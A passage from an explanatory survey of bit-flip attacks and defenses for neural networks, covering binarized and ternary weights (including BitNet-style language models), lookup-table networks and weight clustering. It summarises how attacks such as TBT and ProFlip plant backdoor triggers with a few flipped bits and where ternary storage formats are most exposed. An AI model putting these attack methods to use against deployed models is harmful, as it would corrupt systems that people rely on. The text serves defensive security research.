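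In a binary network, an attacker needs many flips to control even one unit, and controlling it only gives the next layer a wrong +1 or −1 in one channel among dozens. In an ordinary network, a flipped weight can be multiplied by an unusually large activation, and the resulting error can be larger than everything else in the layer. Neither can happen in a binary network, because all inputs and outputs have the same magnitude.

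Binary activations cap the error in a unit's output, which helps against large errors but does little about small ones. A small shift in the sum usually leaves the output unchanged, but if it pushes the sum across the threshold, the output flips between −1 and +1. Averaged over many inputs, a binary unit can even increase the squared error from a tiny disturbance. Attackers look for large errors, so the cap matters more against them than against random faults.

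The same reasoning may explain why ResNet-18 gained so little. RA-BNN makes the inputs to each convolution binary, but a ResNet's shortcut connections can carry values around the convolutions. If those values are not binary, errors can travel along the shortcuts without binarization limiting their size. VGG networks have no shortcuts. This explanation is conjecture, and two families of networks are too few to test it.

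Part of the gain may also come from a weaker attack. Progressive bit search uses gradients to pick candidate bits, but in a network with binary activations the exact gradients are zero almost everywhere, so the search has to use an approximation like the one used in training. It measures the real loss for each candidate before making a flip permanent, but if the approximation ranks the bits badly, the most damaging ones never become candidates and the network looks more robust than it is. Rakin and colleagues report no attack that chooses bits without gradients, so their results can't show how much of the gain comes from the network's robustness and how much from a poor choice of candidates.

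### Growing a wider network

Binarizing all weights and activations lowers ResNet-20's accuracy by ten percentage points. The usual remedy is to give each layer more channels, the parallel outputs of a convolution's filters. Tripling the width brings a binary ResNet-20 close to the 8-bit version's accuracy, but it multiplies the number of weights by nine because each layer's input and output channels both triple.

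RA-BNN instead sets the number of channels in each layer during training. This method is called Early Growth in the 2021 paper and RA-Growth in the 2025 version. Each possible channel has a mask of either 0 or 1, and a mask of 0 disconnects the channel's whole filter from the network. The network starts training at its ordinary width and gains a channel the first time that channel's mask switches to 1.

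A hard switch has the same problem as the sign function, since its gradient is zero almost everywhere. RA-BNN gets around this with a technique called Gumbel-Sigmoid. Each mask has a trainable score m, which the program converts into a number between 0 and 1 in two stages:

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−βm))

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(log π + g₀ − g₁)/T))

Here β and T are constants, and g₀ and g₁ are fresh random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to turn scores into random choices. A higher score makes a high p more likely, but the random numbers occasionally give low-scoring channels a high p too. The program rounds p to 0 or 1, with a cutoff at 0.5, when the network makes a prediction. It uses the unrounded p to compute gradients, so it can train the scores and the weights together. A small T pushes p toward 0 or 1, which keeps it close to its rounded value.

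Growth stops after the early part of training, once the layer widths have settled. The program then removes the masks and unused channels and retrains the weights of the resulting network.

On ResNet-20, growth raised clean accuracy from 82.3% to 90.2% and made the network about seven times as large as the plain binary one. Its effect on robustness is much less clear. The 2021 paper reports that the grown network needed 2,519 flips, but the 2025 version reports 1,150 without explaining the change. The 8-bit baseline needed 28 flips, so the lower figure reduces the gain over it from at least 90 times to about 41 times. The lower figure is also only 6% above the 1,080 flips the plain binary network needed.

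Other networks gained more. The next table gives results from the 2025 version for attacks of up to 5,000 flips. "Failed" means accuracy fell to about 10%.

| Network and data | Plain binary network | Grown network (RA-BNN) | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 82.3%, failed at 1,080 | 90.2%, failed at 1,150 | 7× |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.1%, failed at 666 | 92.9% to 39.9% | 2.8× |
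| VGG-Small, CIFAR-10 | 88.8%, failed at 1,969 | 91.8% to 80.4% | 5.6× |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 66.1% to 15.5% | 72.3% to 54.2% | 3.5× |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 51.9% to 4.3% | 60.9% to 37.1% | 6.2× |

Extra width alone does not protect a network. When Rakin and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of an 8-bit ResNet-20, the number of flips needed to break it rose from 28 to 30 and then 36, which is within the range that repeated runs can produce. Width seems to help mainly when combined with binary activations, perhaps because each unit then sums more inputs and a single flip matters less.

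The ImageNet model has 73 million one-bit weights, compared with 11.7 million 8-bit weights in the original ResNet-18. It takes up 22% less memory despite having over six times as many weights. RA-BNN argues that the extra weights add little or no computation, because earlier work found that one-bit arithmetic cut computation to about a tenth. The paper gives no measured running times, and the saving in computation depends on hardware and software that can exploit one-bit arithmetic.

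A defender also has to train the network from scratch. Wang and colleagues trained two architectures this way on four datasets. In their versions, binary weights lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 11.2 percentage points, and RA-BNN lowered it by 1.2 to 6.3. Both methods lost the most accuracy with ResNet-32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

### Is the attack "completely" defeated?

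RA-BNN's results do not support the 2021 paper's description of it as a complete defense against bit-flip attacks, or the 2025 version's claim that it can "completely defeat" them. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy is 60.9%, eight points below the 8-bit network, and 5,000 flips reduce this to 37.1%, a relative loss of 39%. On CIFAR-10, the grown ResNet-18 lost more than half of its accuracy, and the grown ResNet-20 fell to random guessing after fewer than a quarter of the permitted flips.

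The description is more accurate for the budgets that attackers have demonstrated. Every fully binary network in these tests needed at least 666 flips to fail under progressive bit search, over 13 times the budget of 50. On ImageNet, accuracy falls by an average of about 0.005 points per flip. Early flips probably reduce accuracy by more than that, because the search picks the most damaging ones first, but 50 flips are unlikely to cause a collapse.

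In tests, RA-BNN resisted one kind of attack, an untargeted search, by a wide margin. Attackers with other aims have found binary networks much easier to break.

### Targeted attacks

Rakin and colleagues also tested an attack that forces every input into one class. On VGG-Small, the attack took 28 flips with 8-bit weights, 67 with binary weights, and 3,956 when the activations were binary too. The grown network still had 70.5% accuracy after 5,000 flips. On ResNet-18, the corresponding counts were 20, 145 and 493, and the grown network failed after 4,230 flips.

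For ResNet-20, however, growth reduced resistance to this attack. In the 2021 paper, the attack needed 529 flips on the plain binary network but only 226 on the larger, grown one. Growth therefore does not reliably help against targeted attacks, although 226 flips is still well above a budget of 50. The 2025 version leaves out the ResNet-20 comparison.

Sending all inputs to one class is easy to notice. Wang and colleagues tested three attacks that leave most inputs alone:

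- **TBT** plants a backdoor by changing weights in the last layer only. It picks the hidden units that most affect the chosen class, designs a trigger that activates them, and then alters the weights that connect them to that class.
- **ProFlip** also plants a backdoor, but it can flip bits in any layer.
- **TA-LBF** makes the network misclassify one specific image, without a trigger. Bai et al., in *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, turn the choice of bits into an optimization problem that also tries to preserve accuracy on other images.

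The researchers allowed each attack 50 flips and ran it against ResNet-32 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, a 10-class set with larger pictures. Averaging their results over the eight combinations gives these attack success rates:

| Attack | Undefended | Binary weights | RA-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80% | 81% | 52% |
| TA-LBF | 81% | 99.7% | 99% |
| ProFlip | 88% | 79% | 79% |

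Wang and colleagues conclude that binarization makes networks more vulnerable to targeted attacks. The strongest evidence comes from the TA-LBF attack, which succeeded in at least 90% of attempts against every binary network, compared with 52% to 81% against undefended VGG-16 networks.

The defenses had mixed results against the other two attacks, TBT and ProFlip. Under TBT, networks with binary weights did worse than undefended ones in five of the eight cases, and RA-BNN did worse in three. RA-BNN sometimes helped a good deal. For ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, TBT succeeded 95.8% of the time without a defense, 99.8% with binary weights and 25.5% with RA-BNN. Under ProFlip, both defenses lowered the average success rate by about nine points, to nearly 80%.

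The defenses failed when the attacker could flip more bits. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, ProFlip reached a 100% success rate against both kinds of binary network with well under 500 flips.

In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues found that TBT needed 206 flips on an ordinary network and only 50 on a binarized one to reach a similar success rate. The storage format may explain this. TBT computes new values for a set of weights, then flips the bits needed to produce them. Giving an 8-bit weight an unrelated new value changes four of its bits on average, while changing a binary weight takes only one flip. The ratio of 206 to 50 is close to four, which is consistent with this explanation, though Wang and colleagues do not offer it themselves.

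The position of the attacked weights probably matters too. TBT and TA-LBF change only the last layer, where RA-BNN leaves the inputs unbinarized. A weight flipped there can still be multiplied by a large activation, and the resulting error goes straight into a class score without passing through a binary activation that could limit it. The gradients at the last layer are also exact, so these attacks avoid the approximation that may hamper progressive bit search.

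This weakness is serious in practice because a targeted attacker needs few flips. In a hardware test by Wang and colleagues, flipping ten bits of an undefended ResNet-32 let TBT succeed 77.8% of the time. Their defense adds output heads so that an answer doesn't have to depend on the last layer.

### Five sign flips against 5,000

The most direct challenge to binary networks comes from an untargeted attack that needs neither sample images nor gradients. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) used it against a binarized ResNet-18 in *No Data, No Optimization*, another version of their sign-flip study. The attack ranks the weights in the first ten layers by absolute value and flips the signs of the largest, at most one per convolution kernel.

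| Sign flips | Share of accuracy lost, binarized ResNet-18 | Share lost, full-precision ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 60.7% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 70.6% |

From the third flip on, the binary network did worse than the ordinary one. Galil and colleagues conclude that binarization alone offers negligible protection. They say they followed RA-BNN's recipe, but the plain binary ResNet-18 in RA-BNN took 5,000 flips to lose 92% of its ImageNet accuracy.

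Part of the comparison is uncertain because Galil and colleagues do not name the dataset for their binary network. It is unlikely to be CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. A network that fell from 91% to that level would lose 89% of its accuracy, but theirs lost 96.5%. A dataset with more classes, such as CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, fits better. RA-BNN's plain binary networks withstood thousands of flips on both of these, so the dataset does not explain the roughly thousandfold gap.

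Neither paper explains it either. One conjecture is that some of the attacked layers were not binary. In a fully binary layer, all the weights that share a scale have the same size, so ranking them by size does not show which to flip. The ranking would make sense if the first layer still had full-precision weights, as it does in many binary networks. The attack would then have reversed that layer's largest weights, as it does in an ordinary network. Designers have a good reason not to binarize such layers. In RA-BNN's ImageNet comparison, the best earlier binary networks had 51.9% accuracy with the first and last layers binarized and 59.9% with those layers not binarized.

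Galil and colleagues' attack may also have changed values that RA-BNN's tests left out. Binary networks usually store scale factors and normalization values in a wider format than the weights. Flipping the sign of a filter's scale factor reverses every weight in that filter at once, which is far worse than reversing one. The model sizes listed for RA-BNN come to almost exactly one bit per weight, which leaves no room for such values, and the attack in its tests searches the weight bits. Galil and colleagues describe the candidates for their attack as the parameters of the first ten layers, which could include scale factors and normalization values.

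Finally, the two attacks choose bits differently. If approximate gradients cause progressive bit search to choose the wrong bits, a method that ignores gradients could find damaging flips that the search missed. In that case, RA-BNN would be much less robust than reported.

The first two possibilities seem more plausible. If every weight was binary, the attack had almost no information for choosing which weights to flip. On ImageNet, each filter in ResNet-18's first layer has 147 weights, and it is hard to see how flipping one weight in each of five filters could destroy 90% of the network's accuracy. Five flips could easily do that much damage to a mostly binary network with a few exposed full-precision values.

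Running both attacks on the same trained network and recording which parameters each one flips would settle the question. Until someone does that, a defender who relies on binarization should check that the first and last layers are also binary, and protect the scales and normalization values another way.

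## Ternary weights and lookup-table networks

A ternary network adds zero to the two weight values of a binary network, so each weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale. Ordinary memory stores only zeros and ones, so software must encode the three values in bits, and the damage from a flip depends heavily on the encoding.

### Three values in two bits

Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 is a family of language models with ternary weights. The training code divides each full-precision weight by the mean absolute value of the weights in its matrix, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and clips it to the range −1 to 1. For the weights 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.6, the mean absolute value is 0.3, and the ternary values are +1, 0, +1 and −1. The 1.58 in the name is approximately log₂3, the number of bits of information in one of three equally likely values.

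The simplest codes use two bits per weight, which leaves one of the four patterns unused. *1-bit AI Infra* (2024) gives the code for I2_S, a format in Microsoft's software for running BitNet models on ordinary processors. *FairyFuse* (2026), which describes another program for ternary models, uses one bit to mark positive weights and the other to mark negative ones. The table shows the result of every possible flip.

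| Weight | I2_S code | First bit flipped | Second bit flipped | FairyFuse code | First bit flipped | Second bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 00 | +1 | 0 | 01 | unused | 0 |
| 0 | 01 | unused | −1 | 00 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | 10 | −1 | unused | 10 | 0 | unused |

In I2_S, a single bit flip can turn −1 into +1, as in a binary network, whereas reversing a sign in the FairyFuse code takes two.

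The effect of the unused pattern, 11, depends on the decoder. A decoder for I2_S that subtracts 1 from the stored number would read 11 as +2, a value the network never had in training. Another decoder could read it as zero, or stop and report an error. This error check would catch two of the six possible flips in I2_S, but an attacker who knew about it could avoid it by flipping only the first bit of nonzero weights.

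In the FairyFuse code, 11 can naturally be read as zero. If the program adds the inputs marked positive and subtracts those marked negative, an input with both marks cancels out. Any single bit flip then changes a weight by exactly one unit of scale, half the change in a binary network. For random flips at a low bit error rate p, the expected squared error per weight, in units of the squared scale, is 2p in this code, 4p in a binary network and 5p in I2_S with the subtracting decoder.

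Some software gives up this protection for speed. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) stores each ternary weight as a signed 8-bit integer because the processor instructions it uses take 8-bit inputs. Flipping the top bit of a weight would turn 0 into −128. That change is 128 times the size of the largest ternary weight, whereas in an ordinary 8-bit layer it would be about the size of the largest weight. The ternary network could therefore be far more fragile than an 8-bit one unless the program checks the range of its weights.

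### Five weights in one byte

Denser packings use fewer bits per weight, but one flip can then change several weights at once. Five ternary weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, which fit into the 256 patterns of one byte. A simple way to pack them is to replace −1, 0 and +1 with the digits 0, 1 and 2 and read the five digits as a number in base three:

byte = 81·d₁ + 27·d₂ + 9·d₃ + 3·d₄ + d₅

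The weights +1, 0, −1, 0, +1 become the digits 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and the number 162 + 27 + 0 + 3 + 2 = 194, or 11000010 in binary. Powers of two do not line up with powers of three, so changing one binary digit usually changes several ternary ones:

| Bit flipped | New number | Decoded weights | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| b7 | 66 | −1, +1, 0, 0, −1 | 4 |
| b6 | 130 | 0, 0, +1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| b5 | 226 | +1, +1, 0, −1, 0 | 4 |
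| b4 | 210 | +1, 0, +1, 0, −1 | 2 |
| b3 | 202 | +1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| b2 | 198 | +1, 0, 0, −1, −1 | 3 |
| b1 | 192 | +1, 0, −1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| b0 | 195 | +1, 0, −1, +1, −1 | 2 |

For some other bytes, one flip changes all five weights. The expected squared error for the byte in the table is 9p per weight, well above the figures for the two-bit codes, even though the dense packing has fewer bits to flip. Dense packing also makes errors hard to detect, because only 60 of the 1,944 possible single flips (about 3%) turn a valid byte into one of the 13 unused patterns.

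*Bitnet.cpp* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a format called TL2 that stores three weights as a 4-bit index and a shared sign bit. Flipping the sign bit reverses the sign of every nonzero weight in the group.

BITCOS, one of the newest layouts, may be the most exposed to bit flips. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) describe it in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*. It saves space by giving zeros no sign bit. It stores one bit per weight to record whether the weight is nonzero, followed by a separate list of signs for the nonzero weights only. The decoder reads the signs in order, so if a flip turns a zero into a nonzero weight, that weight takes the next nonzero weight's sign and every later sign shifts by one place.

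On a graphics processor, each column of weights has its own starting point in the list of signs, which should confine the damage to one column. A flip at the start of a column of 4,096 weights with 40% zeros would still give roughly 1,200 weights the wrong sign. Georganas and colleagues designed BITCOS for speed and did not test its resistance to faults, so this estimate is based only on the layout.

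### Which codes real models use

Georganas and colleagues call five weights per byte the prevailing format and describe two-bit packing as widely adopted. compilade, in *ggml-quants : ternary packing for TriLMs and BitNet b1.58*, added one format of each kind to llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. The five-per-byte format, TQ1_0, uses 1.69 bits per weight including scales, and the two-bit format, TQ2_0, uses 2.06. TQ1_0 encodes the five digits as a fraction instead of a whole number, so individual flips have different results from those in the table, but it still mixes five weights in one byte.

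How ternary weights are stored depends on the software as well as the model. According to the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025), the two-billion-parameter BitNet model packs four weights into each byte on GPUs. Microsoft's CPU software offers I2_S, TL2 and a third format for the BitNet family. The page for a more recent model, *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, advertises 1.71 bits per weight but distributes the file in a 2-bit format. A defender therefore has to check the encoding in the deployed file rather than rely on the advertised bit count.

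An error in a scale can do more damage than an error in a single weight. In many of these models, each group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale. With two-bit codes, one bit in every 272 is the top exponent bit of a scale. If the scale is in FP16, flipping that bit usually multiplies every weight in the group by 65,536. BitNet b1.58 uses one scale for an entire weight matrix, which leaves fewer scales to protect, but an error in one affects millions of weights.

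Ternary models can also contain ordinary floating-point weights. In *FairyFuse*, the output head and the input embedding, which turns words into numbers, stay in FP16. The Bonsai model uses ternary weights for both, which removes two large floating-point targets for bit-flip attacks.

### Language models with broken memory cells

Ternary language models have grown quickly. Georganas and colleagues examined 29 of them, including a ternary version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. The only detailed fault tests cover manufacturing defects, rather than attacks, in two older BitNet b1.58 models with 700 million and 3 billion parameters.

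Malhotra and Gupta (2025), in *ReTern*, studied compute-in-memory hardware, which multiplies inputs by weights inside the memory array to avoid moving the weights to a processor. Their design uses the same code as FairyFuse, but in hardware. It stores each weight in two cells, M1 and M2, and computes the weight as M1 − M2, so a pair of ones again cancels to zero. The faults they studied are cells permanently stuck at 0 or 1, which cause no error if the stored weight requires that value.

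ReTern arranges the weights around the faults before the model goes into use:

1. It divides the weights among memory arrays of 64 rows and 64 columns and tests the arrays to find the stuck cells.
2. For each column, it compares the error from storing the weights as they are with the error from storing them with all signs reversed. It keeps the better option. If it reverses a column, the hardware also reverses the column's output, so the final result is the same.
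3. It repairs zeros that a stuck cell has turned into +1 or −1. If M1 is stuck at 1, writing a 1 to M2 brings the weight back to zero.

Reversing the signs of nonzero weights can protect them from stuck-at faults. A weight of +1 is stored with M1 set to 1, so it becomes 0 if M1 is stuck at 0. If the weight is stored as −1 instead, M1 should be 0 anyway, so the fault has no effect. The third step is an earlier technique from the same group, which works best when most weights are zero. Some ternary image classifiers have about 95% zeros, but the two BitNet models have only 37% to 38%, so the technique alone leaves most of their weights unprotected.

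Malhotra and Gupta ran 20 trials at each fault rate and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Perplexity without faults | With 10% of cells stuck | Reduction from ReTern at 10% | Reduction from ReTern at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | about 12 | about 26 | 35% | 10% |
| 3 billion | about 10 | about 15 | 25% | 8% |

The headline figure of 35% therefore applies to the smaller model at the higher fault rate, where ReTern lowers perplexity to about 17, still well above 12. In that case, sign reversal and zero repair each reduce perplexity by 23% on their own. At the 10% fault rate, ReTern also recovers two to six points of accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It needs no retraining and adds about 2% to the memory hardware's energy use, 3% to 7% to its delay and less than 1% to its area.

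The results without ReTern are perhaps more useful for choosing a format. If cells are equally likely to stick at 0 and at 1, a 10% fault rate makes about 5% of the stored bits wrong. At that rate, the 700-million-parameter model's perplexity only doubled, whereas an 8-bit OPT-125M sometimes collapsed at a bit error rate more than 100 times lower. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Malhotra and Gupta placed faults only in the feedforward layers.

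ReTern does not protect against an attacker who flips bits after deployment, because it can only work around faults it has already found. It may also add a target, since the hardware keeps one bit per column to record whether the signs are reversed, and flipping that bit would reverse the output of all 64 weights.

### No test with chosen flips

A literature search found no test of a ternary network against bit flips chosen by an attacker. The closest evidence is from binary weights. The targeted attack by Rakin and colleagues still succeeded against them more than 97% of the time, with about five times as many flips.

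There is little reason to expect ternary language models to do much better. Binary networks resist bit flips mostly because their activations are binary, but BitNet b1.58 keeps 8-bit activations, so an attacker can still choose a weight that multiplies an unusually large activation. Encoding the weights so that no single flip reverses a sign would perhaps double the number of flips needed, but that number usually varies far more than this between attacks, and an attacker could still target the scaling factors.

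### Replacing weights with tables

Networks of lookup tables have no weights. Bacellar and colleagues tested one kind, the differentiable weightless network, in which every value passed between layers is a single bit. Each unit reads a few bits from the previous layer, usually no more than six, through wiring that is random but fixed. It treats those bits as an address and outputs the bit stored at that address in its table.

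A unit with three inputs has a table of eight entries. If the entries for addresses 0 to 7 are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the unit outputs whichever value most of its inputs have. The inputs 1, 0, 1 form address 5, where the table holds a 1. In the last layer, each table votes for one class, and the network predicts the class with the most votes.

Table lookups have no useful gradient, so the training program estimates how flipping each entry would change the loss and adjusts the entries directly using these estimates. Once trained, the network needs no multiplication.

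Flipping the entry at address 5 changes the unit's output only for the inputs 1, 0, 1. If a unit has six inputs and its 64 addresses are equally common, a flip affects one lookup in 64. By contrast, a flipped weight in an ordinary network changes the unit's sum whenever the matching input is not zero. Even when a network reads a damaged entry, only one output bit is wrong. The next table may store the same value at the wrong and right addresses, and a wrong vote in the last layer may not change the winner.

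Bacellar and colleagues prove that the expected error from one flip shrinks as tables grow, but larger tables also have more bits that can flip. At a fixed bit error rate p, the entry a unit reads is wrong with probability p whatever the table's size, so larger tables help against a fixed number of random flips but not against a fixed error rate. Lookup-table networks have an advantage over binary networks at a fixed rate because each unit reads only one stored bit, while a binary unit with 576 inputs relies on 576 at once.

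### Results at high error rates

The tests used the same four tasks as the researchers' comparison of number formats, all from MLPerf Tiny, a set of benchmarks for very small devices. At a bit error rate of 0.1%, the lookup-table networks lost almost no accuracy, while FP32 and FP16 networks lost about 62 points on average. Networks with 8-, 4- and 2-bit integer weights had losses between those of the floating-point and binary networks.

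Bacellar and colleagues then raised the error rate much further and compared the lookup-table networks with the benchmark's standard convolutional networks:

| Share of bits flipped | Floating-point and binary networks | Lookup-table networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | floating-point at chance, binary close behind | – |
| 10% | at chance, about 65 points lost | 2 points lost |
| 20% | at chance | 8 points lost |
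| 50% | at chance | at chance |

This second comparison did not include integer networks. The networks also differ in depth, wiring and size, so the gap reflects the whole design, not just the use of tables. Lookup-table networks are shallow and sparsely connected. In separate tests on ordinary networks, deeper versions failed sooner, and versions with over 90% of their connections removed outlasted dense ones of equal storage size.

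They are also small: the network for handwritten digits takes up 6 kilobytes, compared with 25 for the binary version, 199 for the 8-bit version and 795 for FP32. Flipping 10% of its bits takes about 4,900 flips, which is close to the largest budget in the attack literature, and 50 flips would change only 0.1% of its bits. At the density of weak cells on the A6000 graphics card, 6 kilobytes of memory would contain fewer than one flippable location on average, although an attacker might be able to steer the network into memory that has more.

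### Recovery when every bit flips

Accuracy in some of these networks starts to rise again when more than 50% of the stored bits flip. If every stored bit flips, the first layer outputs the opposite of every correct value. The second layer then has both inverted tables and inverted inputs, and the two errors can cancel.

For example, the majority table should output 1 for the inputs 1, 0, 1. With inverted inputs, the unit reads address 2 instead of address 5. That entry was originally 0, but the flip has changed it to 1, the correct output. This works whenever opposite addresses originally held opposite values. A third layer receives correct inputs but has inverted tables, so its outputs are wrong again.

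Bacellar and colleagues saw this pattern in networks with one to six layers. As the error rate approached 100%, networks with two, four or six layers recovered much of their accuracy, while those with an odd number of layers tended to give inverted outputs. The recovery weakens with depth because not every pair of opposite entries differs. If cancellation succeeds 90% of the time for each pair of layers, and successes are independent, it succeeds 73% of the time across the three pairs in a six-layer network. The effect has little value as a defense because neither ordinary faults nor known attacks invert nearly all of a network's memory.

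### Scale and chosen flips

Nobody has yet shown that tables alone can replace a large convolutional network or a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Researchers have built hybrids that put lookup tables inside a vision transformer, but any weights left in the model still have the weaknesses of their number format. The fault results so far apply to small classifiers.

All of these tests also used random, independent flips. The paper mentions attacks as a possible cause of very high error rates, but none of its tests let an attacker choose the bits. An attacker would look for entries that many inputs address, so the average of one input pattern in 64 would not apply. The training method provides a way to find these entries, because it estimates how much the loss would change if a given entry flipped. Progressive bit search could use those estimates in place of gradients.

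## Clustering weights and limiting their range

A defender can keep ordinary 8-bit weights and train the network so that those weights take values less vulnerable to bit flips. The finished network usually needs no extra memory or special software, so the main drawbacks are the retraining and some loss of accuracy when no bits are flipped.

### Pulling weights into two groups

He and colleagues proposed piecewise clustering as a milder form of binarization. They had noticed that progressive bit search tends to flip the top bit of small weights, for example turning 0 into −128. *Crossfire* (2025), a defense for networks that process graphs, also describes zero and near-zero weights as the typical targets of bit-flip attacks.

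Clustering leaves few weights near zero. It adds a penalty to the loss during training, which Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *ZeBRA*, write as

penalty = λ · (sum over all layers of ‖θ⁺ − mean(θ⁺)‖ + ‖θ⁻ − mean(θ⁻)‖)

Here θ⁺ is the list of a layer's positive weights and θ⁻ is the list of its negative ones. The double bars again stand for the length of a list. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty and is usually 0.001, as in elliothe's public code.

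Suppose a layer has the positive weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and the negative weights −0.1 and −0.3. The positive weights have a mean of 0.3. They differ from it by −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and the Euclidean norm of these differences is 0.37. The negative weights have a mean of −0.2, and the norm of their differences from it is 0.14. The penalty is 0.001 times the sum of the two norms, 0.51, or about 0.0005.

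Training reduces this penalty by raising the weight 0.1 and lowering the weight 0.6. The weights do not all reach their means, because the network needs some of them at other values to keep the ordinary loss low. Their distribution changes from one hump centered on zero to two humps, one on each side of zero.

If the largest weight in a layer is 0.6, an 8-bit format stores 0.1 as the integer 21. Flipping its top bit gives −107, or −0.51, a large weight with the wrong sign. If clustering moves the positive weights to 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, the largest weight is now 0.35 and the format stores 0.3 as 109. The same flip then gives −19, or −0.05. This leaves the weight close to zero, which does less harm than replacing it with a large wrong one. If every weight in a layer had the same magnitude, a top-bit flip would change a weight by about half as much as a flip in a binary network, which reverses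 the sign.

The preference for small weights may not be why clustering helps. For a given input, flipping a weight's top bit changes a unit's output by the same amount whether or not the weight started near zero. The gradients in progressive bit search don't directly favor small weights either, because each bit's gradient is its weight's gradient multiplied by the size of the bit's step, and that product doesn't include the weight's current value.

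Attacks may pick small weights because most weights are small. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve and the largest is four standard deviations from zero, about 80% of them lie between −41 and 41 in 8-bit steps. The flips in elliothe's logs started from −41, 21 and −1, which are typical values for weights picked without regard to size. A better explanation for why clustering helps is that it makes the typical weight larger relative to the largest one, and therefore larger relative to the change a flip causes.

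### Later attacks on clustered networks

Later tests found much smaller gains than the 19.3-fold increase that He and colleagues reported for ResNet-20. Park and colleagues trained clustered versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with several bit widths and values of λ. Progressive bit search needed an average of 38.7 flips to reduce these networks to random guessing, 1.6 times the average of about 24 without clustering (30.3 flips at 8 bits, 24.6 at 6 bits and 16.6 at 4 bits). The true gain may be somewhat larger, because the undefended trials stopped at 50 flips and the averages seem to count failed attacks as 50 flips.

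Park and colleagues also built an attack, ZeBRA, that needs no real images. Many networks contain normalization layers, which store the mean and spread of the activations seen in training. ZeBRA adjusts random images until they produce similar statistics and the network gives them a chosen label. It then runs progressive bit search on these synthetic images. If the result is poor, it generates a new batch and repeats the search.

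Clustering roughly doubled the number of bit flips ZeBRA needed, from about 12 to 22.4, but the clustered networks still failed within half of a 50-flip budget. Keeping the training and test data secret would not have helped, because ZeBRA uses neither. The attacker can also discard batches that produce weak attacks before flipping any bits in the victim's memory.

The cost in clean accuracy depended on the number of bits:

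| Bits per weight | No clustering | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.0005 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.4% | 92.1% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 92.2% | 91.8% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 88.9% | 90.2% | 89.3% |

At 4 bits, clustering improved accuracy. One step of a 4-bit format is a seventh of the largest weight, so rounding distorts small weights badly, and clustering leaves fewer small weights. The improvement could also be partly chance, since 4-bit results varied a good deal in this study. Without clustering, for example, ResNet-32 lost less than a point of accuracy at 4 bits, while ResNet-44 lost more than five.

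Targeted attacks gave mixed results. Rakin and colleagues tried the three versions of their targeted attack on an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network:

| Attacker's aim | Flips without clustering | Flips with clustering | Success rate with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send all inputs to one class | 5.2 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Send one class to another, ignoring the rest | 4.4 | 3.0 | 100% |
| Send one class to another, preserving the rest | 3.6 | 8.6 | 97.8% |

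Only the stealthy attack in the last row became clearly harder. It needed 2.4 times as many flips, but nine is still very few. The drop from 4.4 to 3.0 in the second row is probably noise.

Bai et al. ran a larger test with λ set to 0.001, attacking 1,000 images on each of two datasets. Clustering raised the number of bit flips needed for every attack they tried. The table shows their own attack, TA-LBF, and three earlier ones, including GDA, which finds weight changes by gradient descent.

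| Attack | Flips on CIFAR-10 | Success with clustering | Flips on ImageNet | Success with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-LBF | 5.6 → 18.9 | 100% | 7.4 → 51.1 | 100% |
| GDA | 26.8 → 52.8 | 100% | 18.5 → 107.6 | 100% |
| T-BFA | 9.9 → 45.5 | 98.6% | 24.6 → 273.6 | 90.1% |
| TBT | 246.7 → 254.2 | 52.3% | 577.4 → 1,184.1 | 81.8% |

Clustering's best result is against TA-LBF on ImageNet, where the attack needed seven times as many bit flips, just over 50. However, clustering lowered clean accuracy there from 69.5% to 63.6%, compared with a loss of about one point on CIFAR-10. The attack was still hard to notice because accuracy on other images stayed at 63.5%.

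Clustering was most effective against TBT on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 97.3% to 52.3%, though TBT needed hundreds of flips even without clustering. These results count as adaptive tests because clustering affects the network only through its weights, which the attacker can read.

A follow-up paper, *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022), extended TA-LBF to backdoors by designing the trigger and choosing the bits together. On an undefended ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the attack reached a 95.6% success rate with an average of 3.4 flips. A sevenfold increase would raise that to only about 24 flips.

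### Averaging away a flip

Clustering acts during training. Weight reconstruction, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, acts each time the network runs. It aims to spread the damage from one flip over many weights, in four steps:

1. Divide a layer's weights into groups and compute the mean of each group.
2. Measure how far each weight is from its group's mean.
3. Round these differences to a limited set of values and clip any that are too large.
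4. Add the mean back and use the resulting weights for inference.

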